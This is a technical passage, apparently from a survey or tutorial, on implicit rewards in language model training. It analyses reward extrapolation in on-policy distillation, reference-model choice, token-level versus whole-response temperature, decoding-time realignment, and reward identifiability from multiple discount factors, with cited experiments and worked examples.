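When λ is above 1, the student moves further from the reference model than the teacher did, in the same direction. Yang and colleagues call this reward extrapolation, or ExOPD. They tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One copy became a mathematics teacher through reinforcement learning on 57,000 hard mathematics problems, and another became a code teacher through reinforcement learning on 25,000 programming tasks. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or a program that passed all its tests, and 0 otherwise. The student started as a copy of the original model, which also served as the reference, and trained for 50 steps with λ at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 or 1.5.

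The table gives average accuracy in percent on four mathematics competitions and three programming tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

With λ below 1, the student's accuracy and answer length were between those of the reference model and the teacher, and both grew with λ. At λ = 1.25, the student outperformed the teacher in both subjects. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could drop.

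A teacher trained for longer might have matched the student. Yang and colleagues gave the mathematics teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised its score to 46.9, still below the student's 48.0. But when they used teachers trained for 1,200 steps, the student's lead in mathematics shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3, while its lead in code was 1.2 points. Extrapolation also helped when a 30-billion-parameter teacher taught much smaller students. Increasing λ from 1 to 1.25 raised the mathematics score of a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 23.1 to 25.4 and that of a 4-billion-parameter student from 42.6 to 45.3.

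### Why developers have to find λ by experiment

Suppose a teacher is the exact optimum for a reward r with KL coefficient β_T. Its log ratio is then r/β_T minus log Z(x), so a student trained with weight λ is optimal for the same r with coefficient β_T/λ. Setting λ to 1.25 is equivalent to cutting the KL coefficient by a fifth. A developer who wanted the policy for a coefficient β* could set λ to β_T/β*.

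However, the developer can't determine β_T from the teacher's probabilities. The teacher in Example 1 may come from rewards of (0, 0.693, 1.386) with β_T = 1, or from rewards a tenth as large with β_T = 0.1. If the developer wants β* = 0.5, the right λ is 2 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The resulting students have probabilities of (0.091, 0.182, 0.727) and (0.448, 0.257, 0.295), even though the teacher and the reference model are the same in both cases.

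Yang and colleagues trained their teachers with a KL coefficient of zero, so the experiments above had no β_T to find. Without a KL penalty, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, and the teachers stayed near the original model only because training took a limited number of small steps. The teachers' log ratios still form an implicit reward, but it isn't the 0-or-1 reward on another scale. If it were, all correct answers to a problem would have the same log ratio, and all wrong answers would share another.

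The drop in accuracy at λ = 1.5 also suggests that the log ratio is not a rescaled measure of correctness. At the exact optimum, the student's expected log ratio cannot fall as λ grows, because its rate of increase equals the variance of the log ratio under π_λ. In Example 1, the expected true reward rises from 0.520 at λ = 0 to 0.866 at λ = 1 and 1.134 at λ = 2. If the log ratio measured only correctness, accuracy would rise too. Either the log ratio also rewards things other than correctness, or training fell short of the optimum. Yang and colleagues favour the first explanation. They suspect that the student exploits tokens whose log ratios are too large, and that the implicit reward is higher for long answers, since answers grew longer as λ increased.

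### Later results with λ above 1

The best λ varied even between closely related tasks. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REOPD*, repeated the Qwen3-4B experiments with a range of fixed λ values. Accuracy was highest at 1.25 for mathematics (47.47%) and at 1.5 for code (63.60%). At 1.25, code accuracy was 61.72%, below the 62.55% of plain distillation, whereas Yang and colleagues had found an improvement in code at that value.

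Sun and colleagues propose setting λ automatically to 1 + γq. The weight q lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for tokens to which the student and teacher give similar probabilities. The value of γ is the same throughout a batch of text and is at most 1. This method scored 47.66% in mathematics and 63.45% in code, about the same as the best fixed values of λ. The differences of 0.19 and 0.15 points are too small to mean much with a few thousand sampled answers.

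The method still needs settings chosen by hand. γ reached or nearly reached its cap by the end of every run, so the choice of cap largely determined how strongly the student extrapolated. With q in place, a fixed γ of 0.25 also gave 47.66% in mathematics. A factor that varies from token to token changes the relative sizes of the rewards as well as their scale, so the student learns from a different reward than the teacher's.

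Other groups found cases where extrapolation failed. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four pairs of a starting model and the same model after reinforcement learning. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) distilled three teachers into Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows average scores on mathematics tests. The two papers used different tests, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

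| Source | Teacher | λ = 1 | λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Chen and colleagues | JustRL-1.5B | 52.90 | 49.87 |
| | Just-Qwen3-4B | 59.24 | 48.75 |
| | Just-Llama-3.2-3B | 1.08 | 6.95 |
| | Just-Phi-4-mini | 12.90 | 12.22 |
| Fang, Zhong and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 42.87 | 47.08 |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 43.15 | 44.97 |
| | MiMo-7B-RL | 50.65 | 44.40 |

In the first four rows, the extrapolated student scored below its teacher, and in three of them it scored below the untouched student. On Qwen3-4B it lost 14 points. Plain distillation also made the student worse in those three cases, and for Llama it did more damage than extrapolation, so extrapolation is not the only cause. JustRL gives the clearest evidence that extrapolation lowers scores, because plain distillation worked there and scores still fell from 52.9 at λ = 1 to 49.9 at λ = 1.25 and 46.2 at λ = 2.

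Li, Chen and colleagues blame noise in the training signal. The signal for each token is a difference of log-probabilities, computed only at the token the student sampled, and extrapolation adds a term whose variance is (λ − 1)² times that of the teacher's log ratio. They point out that this term remains even when the student matches the teacher. However, the student's target is the extrapolated distribution, π_λ. When the student's next-token distribution matches that of π_λ, the signal is the same for every token, because the variation in the added term cancels against the other terms. Noise can therefore make the target hard to reach, but it disappears once the student reaches it.

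Their method, RIDE, extrapolates the network's internal activations instead of its probabilities, which removes this source of noise. RIDE's average was above the teacher's on all four pairs, though on three of them the margin was within one standard deviation across training runs. RIDE also has a factor λ, which they set to 1.25 based on a sweep.

Extrapolation can also magnify a teacher's mistakes, because the log ratio is large for any behaviour that is much more common in the teacher than in the reference model, whether or not it is desirable. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers to make a specific error in about a fifth of their outputs, such as closing a list one item early. For a single choice between an error and its correct alternative, the target's log-odds are λ times the teacher's plus (1 − λ) times the reference model's. If the error rate is 20% for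 the teacher and 0.1% for the reference model, λ = 1.4 gives a target error rate of 69%.

Students may not reach this target, because this kind of training changes rare choices slowly. At λ = 1.4, the error rate barely moved within 42 steps in seven of eight combinations of model and error. In the eighth, it rose by 23.6 points on average, with a confidence interval from 0 to 70.

The same λ can also move the student by very different amounts at different points in a text. Changing λ has no effect on the target where the teacher agrees with the reference model, but a small increase can move the target a long way where the two differ greatly. Fang, Wang and Pei (2026), in *D^2-OPD*, therefore limit the KL divergence between target and teacher directly, at every prefix. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, their method averaged 47.19 on three mathematics tests, compared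 with 32.08 for ExOPD and 27.57 for plain distillation. Removing the limit, which was one of several changes, lowered the score to 43.30. They used a limit of 1 in two settings and 4 in the third, so the scale again came from trial runs.

### The choice of reference model

At λ = 1 the reference model has no effect on the optimum. At any other λ it does. If another model, π_alt, takes the place of π_ref, the teacher's log ratio changes by

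log [π_ref(y|x) / π_alt(y|x)].

This term depends on the response, so it isn't a prompt offset and can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose a second reference model in Example 1 gives the answers probabilities (0.25, 0.50, 0.25). The same teacher's implicit rewards are then (0, −0.693, 0.693) instead of (−0.693, 0, 0.693), so y₁ ranks above y₂. At λ = 2, the student becomes (0.182, 0.091, 0.727). Both references lead to the same student at λ = 1.

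When teacher and student come from the same model, that model is the natural reference. When a large teacher trains a small student, the reference could be either the student's starting model or the teacher before reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues argue for the earlier teacher and call the switch "reward correction". The ratio of the teacher's probabilities to those of its earlier version shows what reinforcement learning changed, while the ratio to the student's starting model also includes every other difference between the large model and the small one.

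Testing this correction required the teacher's earlier version, which the researchers did not have for the 30-billion-parameter model. They instead used their own Qwen3-4B teachers, with the original Qwen3-4B as the corrected reference and Qwen3-1.7B as the student. The correction improved ExOPD's average accuracy in both mathematics and code. However, developers need access to the teacher's earlier version and must run every response through that model, which is larger than the student, to get its log-probabilities.

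If the aim is to recover the reward for a training run, the implicit reward should use the model that the run started from as its reference. The evidence is mixed on which reference produces the best student. Fang, Wang and Pei found that ExOPD beat plain distillation by 4.5 and 5.8 points in two settings with the teacher's earlier version as the reference. It lost by 5.1 points in a third, where they had to use the student as the reference. But the three settings also used different models, with one training run each. In the first setting, their own method scored 45.12 with the student as the reference, 44.27 with the teacher's earlier version, and 47.19 with the two combined.

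Fang, Zhong and colleagues measured the gap in log-probability between a 4-billion-parameter teacher and its student, Qwen3-1.7B, on the student's answers. The gap averaged 1.226 for tokens of style, such as formatting and connecting phrases, and 0.347 for mathematical tokens. Mathematical tokens were about eight times as common, so style does not account for most of the reward, but the average style token contributes 3.5 times as much as the average mathematical token. Using an earlier version of the same model may not remove this imbalance, because the corresponding ratio between the student and its own pretrained version was 4.1.

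RIDE provides a more direct check, because its reference model defines the direction of extrapolation. The student averaged 56.38 when the reference was the teacher's true starting model and 54.75 when it was an unrelated mathematics model of the same architecture. The latter is hardly better than the 54.50 the student reached without extrapolation.

The reward and the penalty can also use different reference models. Fang, Wang and Pei describe a method of this kind, Direct-OPD, whose target is proportional to

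π_student(y|x) × [π_T(y|x) / π_before(y|x)]^(1/α),

where π_student is the student's starting model, π_before is the teacher's, and α is the weight of the penalty. If the teacher is optimal for r with coefficient β_T, this target is the optimal policy for the same r with the student's own starting model as the reference and a coefficient of αβ_T. The new reference leaves the reward unchanged here, unlike in ExOPD. But the coefficient still contains the unknown β_T, so α has the same problem as λ.

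### What fixes the scale

If we know β, we can convert log ratios into rewards in the units used for training. The meaning of those units depends on where the reward came from. If a correct answer earned exactly 1 point more than a wrong one, and training reached the optimum, the log ratios of a right and a wrong answer would differ by 1/β, so we could calculate β from a single such pair.

With human comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model measures rewards in log-odds. Judges in Example 1 prefer y₃ to y₁ at odds of 4 to 1, so the rewards must differ by log 4, or 1.386. Doubling all the rewards would make the odds 16 to 1, which contradicts the labels. The preference data therefore determine the scale of the rewards, which the policy alone leaves open.

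In DPO, the developer also chooses β. With the same judgements and β = 0.1, the log-ratio gap between y₃ and y₁ grows to 13.86, and the policy gives y₃ 99.9% of the time. An observer who knows that β was 0.1 recovers the judges' odds of 4 to 1 for y₃ over y₁, but one who assumes β = 1 infers odds of about a million to 1.

Even on this scale, a larger reward difference doesn't always mean a larger difference in quality, because the unit also depends on how consistent the judges are. If half of them answered at random when comparing y₃ and y₁, only 65% would choose y₃, and the apparent reward gap would shrink from 1.386 to 0.619.

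### Ratios of reward gaps

Some comparisons between prompts need no value of β at all, provided that training used one β for all of them. Write L(x) for the difference between the log ratios of two chosen responses to prompt x. The reward gap between them is βL(x), because the prompt offset cancels. For two responses to another prompt x′ the gap is βL(x′). Dividing one by the other gives

(reward gap on x) / (reward gap on x′) = L(x) / L(x′),

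as long as the second gap isn't zero. The ratio is the same in every reward that would produce the policy from the given reference model with a common β, so it is identified.

For instance, suppose Examples 1 and 2 are two prompts given to the same model. The log ratios of y₃ and y₁ differ by 1.386, and those of Be and Bf by 2.197. The second reward gap is therefore 1.585 times the first, whether β is 1, 0.1 or unknown. Temperatures behave similarly: Celsius and Fahrenheit disagree about the size of a temperature difference but agree that one difference is twice another. (Measures of distance between rewards that first rescale each reward rely on the same fact.)

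The result fails if β varies between prompts. If training used β = 1 for the first prompt and 0.5 for the second, the true ratio would be 0.792, and the first prompt would have the larger gap. Similarly, if λ varies between prompts during distillation, the student does not keep the teacher's ratios of reward gaps, even if it ranks the answers to each prompt as the teacher does.

### The same reward at two values of β

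Suppose a developer trains two policies from the same reference model, on the same reward, with coefficients β₁ and β₂. For any pair of responses with different rewards, the log-ratio gap under the first policy divided by the gap under the second is β₂/β₁. In Example 1, the gap between y₃ and y₁ is 1.386 in the policy for β = 1 and 2.773 in the policy for β = 0.5, so an observer can infer that the second coefficient is half the first. But coefficients of 10 and 5, with rewards ten times as large, would produce the same two policies. An observer who also knows one of the coefficients can work out the other and the scale of the reward.

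More values of β give more ratios but never an absolute scale. They can also be used to check the assumption of a common reward, because under that assumption the quotient of the two gaps must be the same for every pair of responses and every prompt. A teacher and its exact ExOPD student pass this check by construction, with a quotient equal to λ.

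## Sampling temperature applied token by token

Changing the sampling temperature T makes a language model's answers more or less predictable without training it. The model's logits are divided by T before they are turned into probabilities. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one makes likely tokens more likely, and a higher one evens the probabilities out. This resembles a change of reward scale, since a smaller β also sharpens a policy. But β acts on whole responses, while temperature acts on one token at a time, so the two generally lead to different policies.

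### Why the order of two answers can change

Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

π_T(a|s) = π(a|s)^(1/T) / Z_T(s), with Z_T(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)^(1/T)

(The subscript T stands for temperature here, not for a teacher.) Taking logarithms and adding up over a response gives

log π_T(y|x) = (1/T) log π(y|x) − Σ_s log Z_T(s),

where the last sum runs over the prompt and every later prefix at which the model chose a token. If this sum were the same for every response, it would act as a prompt offset and do no harm. In general it depends on the path. For T below 1, Z_T(s) is close to 1 where the model is nearly sure of the next token and much smaller where many tokens are about equally likely. Subtracting the logarithms therefore favours responses that pass through uncertain points.

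In Example 2, setting T = 0.5 squares every token probability before rescaling. Z_T is 0.52 at the root, 0.5 after A and 0.82 after B. The table compares the resulting response probabilities with those obtained by squaring the probabilities of whole responses and rescaling once.

| Answer | T = 1 | Whole responses sharpened | Tokens sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ac | 0.300 | 0.289 | 0.346 |
| Ad | 0.300 | 0.289 | 0.346 |
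| Be | 0.360 | 0.416 | 0.304 |
| Bf | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

At T = 1, the log-probability of Be is 0.182 higher than that of Ac. Sharpening whole responses at T = 0.5 doubles this gap to 0.365. Sharpening token by token also doubles it, but then subtracts log(0.82/0.5), or 0.495, so the gap becomes −0.130 and Ac becomes more likely than Be. The order changes at a temperature of about 0.61.

The reference model in Example 2 gives all four answers the same probability, so the middle column of sharpened values is also the optimal policy for half the original β. The last column differs because the soft value after B depends on β. With the reward on the last token, halving β raises this value from −0.223 to 0.024, because steering towards e is penalised less. The optimal policy for the halved β uses the new soft value at the first token, whereas lowering the temperature only doubles the old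 log ratio of B.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) gives a similar two-token example, in which one first token leads to one likely completion and the other to many less likely ones. Sharpening the distribution over whole responses favours the token with the one likely completion, while low-temperature sampling token by token favours the other. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, had already called token-level temperature "myopic" and fine-tuned models to imitate sampling with temperature applied to whole responses.

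*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) derives the missing correction exactly, showing that sharpening whole responses amounts to low-temperature sampling with an extra factor for each token that depends on what can follow the token. In the notation of *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026), this factor is the sum, over all continuations, of their probabilities raised to the power 1/T. In Example 2 it is 0.5 for A and 0.82 for B. Multiplying the squared probabilities of A and B, 0.36 and 0.16, by these factors and rescaling gives B a probability of 0.422, compared with 0.308 under token-level temperature. The factor favours tokens whose continuations are more peaked, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) notes. Real models have far too many continuations to sum over, so methods that aim for the whole-response distribution have to rely on estimates.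 *Power-SMC* (2026), for example, samples tokens from a simpler distribution and corrects with importance weights.

### When the two procedures agree

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that sharpening tokens and sharpening whole responses give the same policy exactly when the product of the Z_T values is the same along every complete path. This is always true when every answer is one token long, because each path then has only the Z_T value at the prompt. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, require the same Z_T at every reachable prefix, but this isn't necessary. If e and f were equally likely in Example 2, Z_T would be 0.52 at the prompt and 0.5 after either first token, and the two procedures would still agree.

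As T approaches zero, each next-token distribution concentrates on its most probable token, unless there is a tie. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) uses this limit as a baseline for distillation. Always taking the most probable token, called greedy decoding, misses Be, the most probable answer in Example 2, whereas sharpening the distribution over whole responses converges on it. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that raising a token-level temperature can make whole responses less varied. This can happen when the higher temperature moves probability towards early tokens with predictable continuations.

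Whole-response sharpening is closer to changing β, but it doesn't necessarily give better answers. Zenn and Geiping compared eight ways of generating text on six benchmarks. Across different questions, the more probable responses were often the correct ones, but among responses to the same question, probability was a poor guide to correctness. Settings that produced more probable text did not reliably raise accuracy.

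### A tempered policy and an untempered reference

The reference model introduces another error, even for one-token answers. If log-probabilities for the policy come from a run at temperature T and those for the reference model from a run at temperature 1, the log ratio becomes

log [π_T(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = (1/T) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + (1/T − 1) log π_ref(y|x) − Σ_s log Z_T(s).

The first term is the correct log ratio, rescaled. The middle term does not depend on what training changed. For T below 1, it lowers the score of any response that has low probability under the reference model.

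The middle term is the same for all four answers in Example 2, but it varies between answers in Example 1. If the three answers in Example 1 are single tokens, the policy at T = 0.5 becomes (0.167, 0.167, 0.667), and its log ratios to the untempered reference are −1.099, −0.405 and 0.981. The step from y₁ to y₂ is now 0.693 and the step from y₂ to y₃ is 1.386, although the true rewards rise by equal steps. No choice of β can correct this, because a scale factor cannot make unequal steps equal.

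In Example 1, tempering both models at T = 0.5 restores equal steps of 1.386, so for one-token answers it only changes the scale. Tempering both models does not help with longer answers. In Example 2, the reference model's Z_T values are all 0.5, so they cancel when answers are compared, but Ac still ranks above Be because of the policy's Z_T values.

### Decoding-time realignment

Some methods adjust a trained model by mixing its next-token distribution with another model's. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such method, DeRa, for trying other values of β without retraining. The exact mixture over whole responses, π(y|x)^λ π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) rescaled to sum to 1, is the optimal policy for a KL coefficient of β/λ, as in reward extrapolation. Its normalising sum is impractical to compute, so DeRa applies the same formula to each next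 token instead. At every step, it runs both models, adds λ times the trained model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's, and samples from the resulting distribution. This roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate text.

Rescaling at every token makes DeRa an approximation unless λ is 0 or 1. At λ = 2, DeRa gives the responses in Example 2 the probabilities in the last column of the table above, so Ac is more likely than Be, while a model retrained to the optimum at half the β would make Be more likely. The error is smaller at λ = 0.5, where DeRa gives Be a probability of 0.337, compared with 0.317 for the exact mixture, and ranks the responses in the correct order.

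Liu and colleagues tested how well the approximation holds by retraining models at other values of β. In a simple test, a small T5 model wrote summaries and received a reward of 0 if the length was within a set range and −1 otherwise. DeRa and the retrained models had similar average rewards and length distributions for every λ.

They then trained a larger T5 model to summarise Reddit posts with β = 0.1 and tried λ from 0.5 to 10, which corresponds to β from 0.2 down to 0.01. They used the language model PaLM 2 to compare summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa's win rates were generally close to those of the retrained models, even for λ above 1. Judging by either set of win rates, the original β seemed too large.

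DeRa did less well on a measure based on log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues counted how often a model assigned a higher average log-probability per token to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected. DeRa matched the retrained models for small λ, but the gap grew as λ increased. This test is more relevant to recovering rewards, because two models can write summaries of similar quality and still imply different reward differences between given responses.

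DeRa can still help find a promising β. For the chat model Zephyr-7b, trained with β = 0.1, results with DeRa suggested that a β of 0.2 would do almost as well on MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored from 1 to 10. A model retrained with that value scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original.

Liu and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 in their Zephyr demonstrations. This divides both weights in the mixture by 0.7, so they add up to 1.43 instead of 1. Even at λ = 1, the text then comes from a sharper distribution than the trained model's own.

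### Proxy tuning and later mixtures

Proxy tuning transfers the effect of training from one model to another, usually from a small one to a large one. Rafailov and colleagues write its next-token distribution as proportional to

π_base(a|s) [π_proxy(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]^w,

where π_base is the model to be steered, π_proxy is a trained model, π_ref is that model's reference and w is a weight. (They call the weight β, but it is not the KL coefficient.) In effect, the method adds the proxy's advantages to the base model's log-probabilities.

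With λ = 1, DeRa returns the trained model. Proxy tuning has no similarly safe setting, because the proxy's advantages contain soft values computed for its own reference model, and the base model may continue the same text differently. Suppose the two models of Example 2 steer the base model from the earlier discussion of advantages, which already writes e after B with probability 0.9. With that base model as the reference, B has an advantage of 0.044, so the exact optimum raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.522. Proxy tuning at w = 1 instead uses the proxy's advantage of −0.223 and lowers the probability to 0.4.

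More recent methods use such mixtures as training targets. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to match DeRa's next-token distribution, which avoids running two models afterwards. The result is still an approximation because the target is the token-level mixture. Li and colleagues (2026), who developed RIDE, use the same combination of logits to describe extrapolation beyond a teacher. They note that the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, removes the normalising constant. This is correct for choosing the next token at a given prefix, but the constants differ between prefixes and so affect comparisons of whole responses.

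### The teacher's temperature in distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, but the teacher's temperature can still affect training. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes this temperature, τ, in the definition of the reward. The reward for each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability at temperature τ, and the objective adds the student's entropy with a fixed weight of 1. The optimal student therefore matches the teacher's distribution at temperature τ. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.75 multiplies the reward differences between tokens at the same prefix by 4/3. Differences between whole responses also change through the normalizing terms Z_τ, which vary with the prefix.

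Cui and colleagues ran two small pilot studies before choosing τ for DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. In the first, the teacher answered each competition problem once. Its accuracy, averaged over three competitions, was 39.9% at a temperature of 0.1, 41.4% at 0.5, 41.7% at 0.75, 28.9% at 1 and 0% at 1.5. In the second, they trained one student with each of these values as the scoring temperature. The student trained with τ = 0.75 was the strongest, and they adopted that value.

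They describe 0.75 as a working choice, not an optimum. The teacher's accuracy was only 0.31 points higher at 0.75 than at 0.5, and the order reversed when every problem counted equally. Each training curve came from a single run, and the one at 1.5 covered only the first 20 of 100 iterations. The teacher's accuracy is also indirect evidence, because a temperature that improves the text a teacher writes may not improve its scoring of a student's text.

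Other teams chose different temperatures. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reports that a teacher temperature of 0.2 with a student temperature of 1 made training unstable, and that 0.8 for both models did worse than 1 for both. If both temperatures apply to scoring, a different target can't explain the worse result at 0.8, because two models that match at 0.8 also match at 1. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) scores the teacher at 0.5 and the student at 1. In its experiments with forward KL, which averages the log ratio over the teacher's next-token probabilities, changing the temperatures for generating text while keeping those for scoring fixed had little effect on accuracy.

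### Recording the temperature

Before computing an implicit reward, a researcher should record the temperature used for each model's log-probabilities and the temperature used to generate any samples, because software may treat the two differently. For instance, *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* mentions a patch that makes SGLang, a program for running language models, apply temperature when it processes existing text.

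The safest course is to rescore the saved text with both models at T = 1. Each response then gets the right log ratio, whatever temperature produced it. Averages over the samples still depend on the sampling temperature. In Example 2, the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses is 0.167 when sampled at T = 1 and 0.230 when sampled at T = 0.5, although the models and each response's score are the same in both cases.

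If the models are no longer available, we can still undo a known temperature from a record of the full next-token distribution. Raising the probabilities to the power T and rescaling them turns 0.988 and 0.012 after B back into 0.9 and 0.1. This requires more than the chosen tokens' probabilities, because Z_T(s) also depends on the other tokens' probabilities.

If the model is available, the recorded log-probabilities are enough to recover an unknown temperature. At each prefix, plotting them against the model's log-probabilities at T = 1 gives a straight line with slope 1/T. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) uses this slope to measure how much sharpening a student has learned in training. The slope reliably measures token-level temperature, but it can mislead about whole-response sharpening. In the whole-response column for Example 2, the slope is 2 after B but 0.78 at the first token, which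 alone would suggest a temperature above 1.

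## What a second discount factor or environment would reveal

Shaping can move credit from one token to another without changing the optimal policy. The formulas so far have used a discount factor γ of 1, which weights all rewards equally. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less, and a reward n tokens ahead has γⁿ times the weight of an immediate one. If a developer trained a second model on the same reward with γ = 0.5, moving credit between tokens would usually change the second model but not the first. Comparing the two models could then show where the reward falls.

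### Two agents with the same reward

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much two such agents reveal. Their agents maximise discounted reward plus an entropy bonus with weight β. (A KL penalty amounts to the same thing once β log π_ref, which is known, is added to each token's reward.) Their first theorem is about one agent. For any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward that makes the observed policy optimal and gives it the soft value v:

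r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states. The policy does not restrict v. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers because its probabilities sum to 1 at each state. This leaves n free numbers, one for each state.

Economists already knew of this ambiguity. Kang reports that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that two payoff functions with the same choice probabilities differ only by what machine learning calls shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the one-agent result to infinite sets of states and actions, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. In that setting, rewards with the same optimal behaviour differ by shaping and by arbitrary changes on events of probability zero. Their extension covers a single environment (one set of rules for how actions lead to new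 states), so it does not generalise the two-agent theorem that follows.

Suppose two agents are optimal for the same reward, and an observer knows both policies, both discount factors, both environments and β. Each policy gives its own expression for the reward. Setting the two expressions equal gives a system of linear equations for the two value functions. Cao and colleagues call the pair value-distinguishing if the equation

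w₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[w₂(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. Under this condition, either no reward fits both agents or exactly one does, up to an added constant. There are nk equations for 2n unknowns, so the condition tends to hold when different actions lead to sufficiently different next states.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this condition into a test a computer can run. They put the equations in a matrix with 2n columns and prove that the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1. In 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as required. In a grid of 100 squares, they recovered the reward up to a constant once by changing how noisy the agent's movements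 were and once by changing only the discount factor.

### Two discount factors on the tree of prefixes

The following application to text is not theirs. Suppose a developer trains two models from the same reference model, with the same token reward and the same β, but with different known discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Let r and r′ be any two token rewards that fit both models. Let W₁ be the soft value that r′ implies under the first discount factor minus the soft value that r implies, and define W₂ in the same way for the second. With a discount factor, the central equation for token scores is

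β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Both rewards satisfy it for both models, so

r′(s,a) − r(s,a) = W₁(s) − γ₁W₁(s′) = W₂(s) − γ₂W₂(s′).

For the end-of-text token, the equation reduces to W₁(s) = W₂(s), because the token leads to the end of the response, where every soft value is zero. A language model gives this token positive probability after every prefix, so W₁ and W₂ agree everywhere and we can write W for both.

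For any other token, W(s) now cancels and γ₁W(s′) = γ₂W(s′) remains. Since the discount factors differ, W(s′) must be zero. Every prefix except the prompt comes from adding a token to a shorter one, so W is zero at all of them. No token leads to the prompt, so W(x) can still take any value. The rewards r and r′ are therefore identical after the first token, and at the first token they differ by W(x), whatever that token is.

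A second discount factor thus determines how reward is split over tokens but leaves one constant undetermined for each prompt. These constants are independent because the trees of different prompts never meet. The theorem leaves only one constant in total, but it requires a value-distinguishing environment. The tree isn't one, because a function that is zero everywhere except at the prompts satisfies the equation and is not constant. In another proof, Cao and colleagues note that adding a constant to all the rewards in a state doesn't affect an agent's decisions if the agent leaves that state at once and never returns, as is the case for a prompt. If the trees of several prompts share one end state, the rank in Rolland and colleagues' test for two discount factors falls short by exactly the number of prompts.

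### A check with two tokens

The three token rewards in Example 2 all lead to the same policy when γ = 1, but to different first tokens when γ = 0.5.

| Token reward | Probability of B, γ = 1 | Probability of B, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratios | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| All reward on the last token | 0.400 | 0.449 |
| Extra credit for B | 0.400 | 0.551 |

When all reward is on the last token, discounting halves the soft values that follow A and B, so the probabilities of the two tokens move closer together. In the last row, B's extra reward counts in full, but the later penalty that would cancel it without discounting counts only half.

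A second model would distinguish these three rewards, but in Example 2 one constant would remain undetermined. Every answer there has exactly two tokens, so adding 3 to the reward of the second token of every answer changes neither model. To determine this constant, the model must also be able to stop immediately. In Example 3, the reference model therefore chooses A, B or an immediate stop with probability 1/3 each, and an immediate stop has reward 0. The rest is as in Example 2, with β = 1 and all reward on the last token.

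| First token | Reference probability | Policy, γ = 1 | Policy, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.366 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.299 |
| Stop | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.334 |

An observer can work out the reward from only these probabilities, the second-token probabilities, β and the discount factors. The log of the ratio between the probabilities of A and stop equals r(A) + γV(A) − r(stop), since the reference probabilities cancel. It is 0.182 for γ = 1 and 0.091 for γ = 0.5. The difference, 0.091, equals 0.5 × V(A), so V(A) is 0.182. The same steps give −0.223 for V(B).

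The other rewards follow. The log ratio of c is 0, so its reward is 0 + 0.182 = 0.182. The reward of e is 0.588 − 0.223 = 0.365, and that of f is −1.833. The difference r(A) − r(stop) is 0.182 − 0.182 = 0, and r(B) − r(stop) is also 0. The observer now knows that the reward falls on the last token, instead of having to assume it. But the observer still can't tell whether A, B and stop all earn 0 or all earn 5, because neither model would change.

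In longer texts, V(s′) itself depends on the discount factor. The log ratios of the end token after s′ then give the difference D = V₁(s′) − V₂(s′). Comparing the token that leads to s′ with the end token, as above, gives G = γ₁V₁(s′) − γ₂V₂(s′). Solving for the second value gives

V₂(s′) = (G − γ₁D) / (γ₁ − γ₂).

### Why further runs do not reveal the prompt offset

A third or fourth discount factor would not determine the constant for each prompt. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts identifies the reward, even up to a constant, if part of the state changes in a way that depends only on its own previous value. Their examples include the weather and stock prices. The prompt is an extreme case, because it never changes while the model writes.

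The constant also doesn't affect predictions. In a windy grid world with 400 states, Rolland and colleagues could not recover the true reward, and adding experts beyond the fourth gave no more information. Yet the reward they inferred produced the right policy under a new distribution of winds. Similarly, two discount factors are enough to predict how a model would answer each prompt under any third, because the prompt offset doesn't affect the answers.

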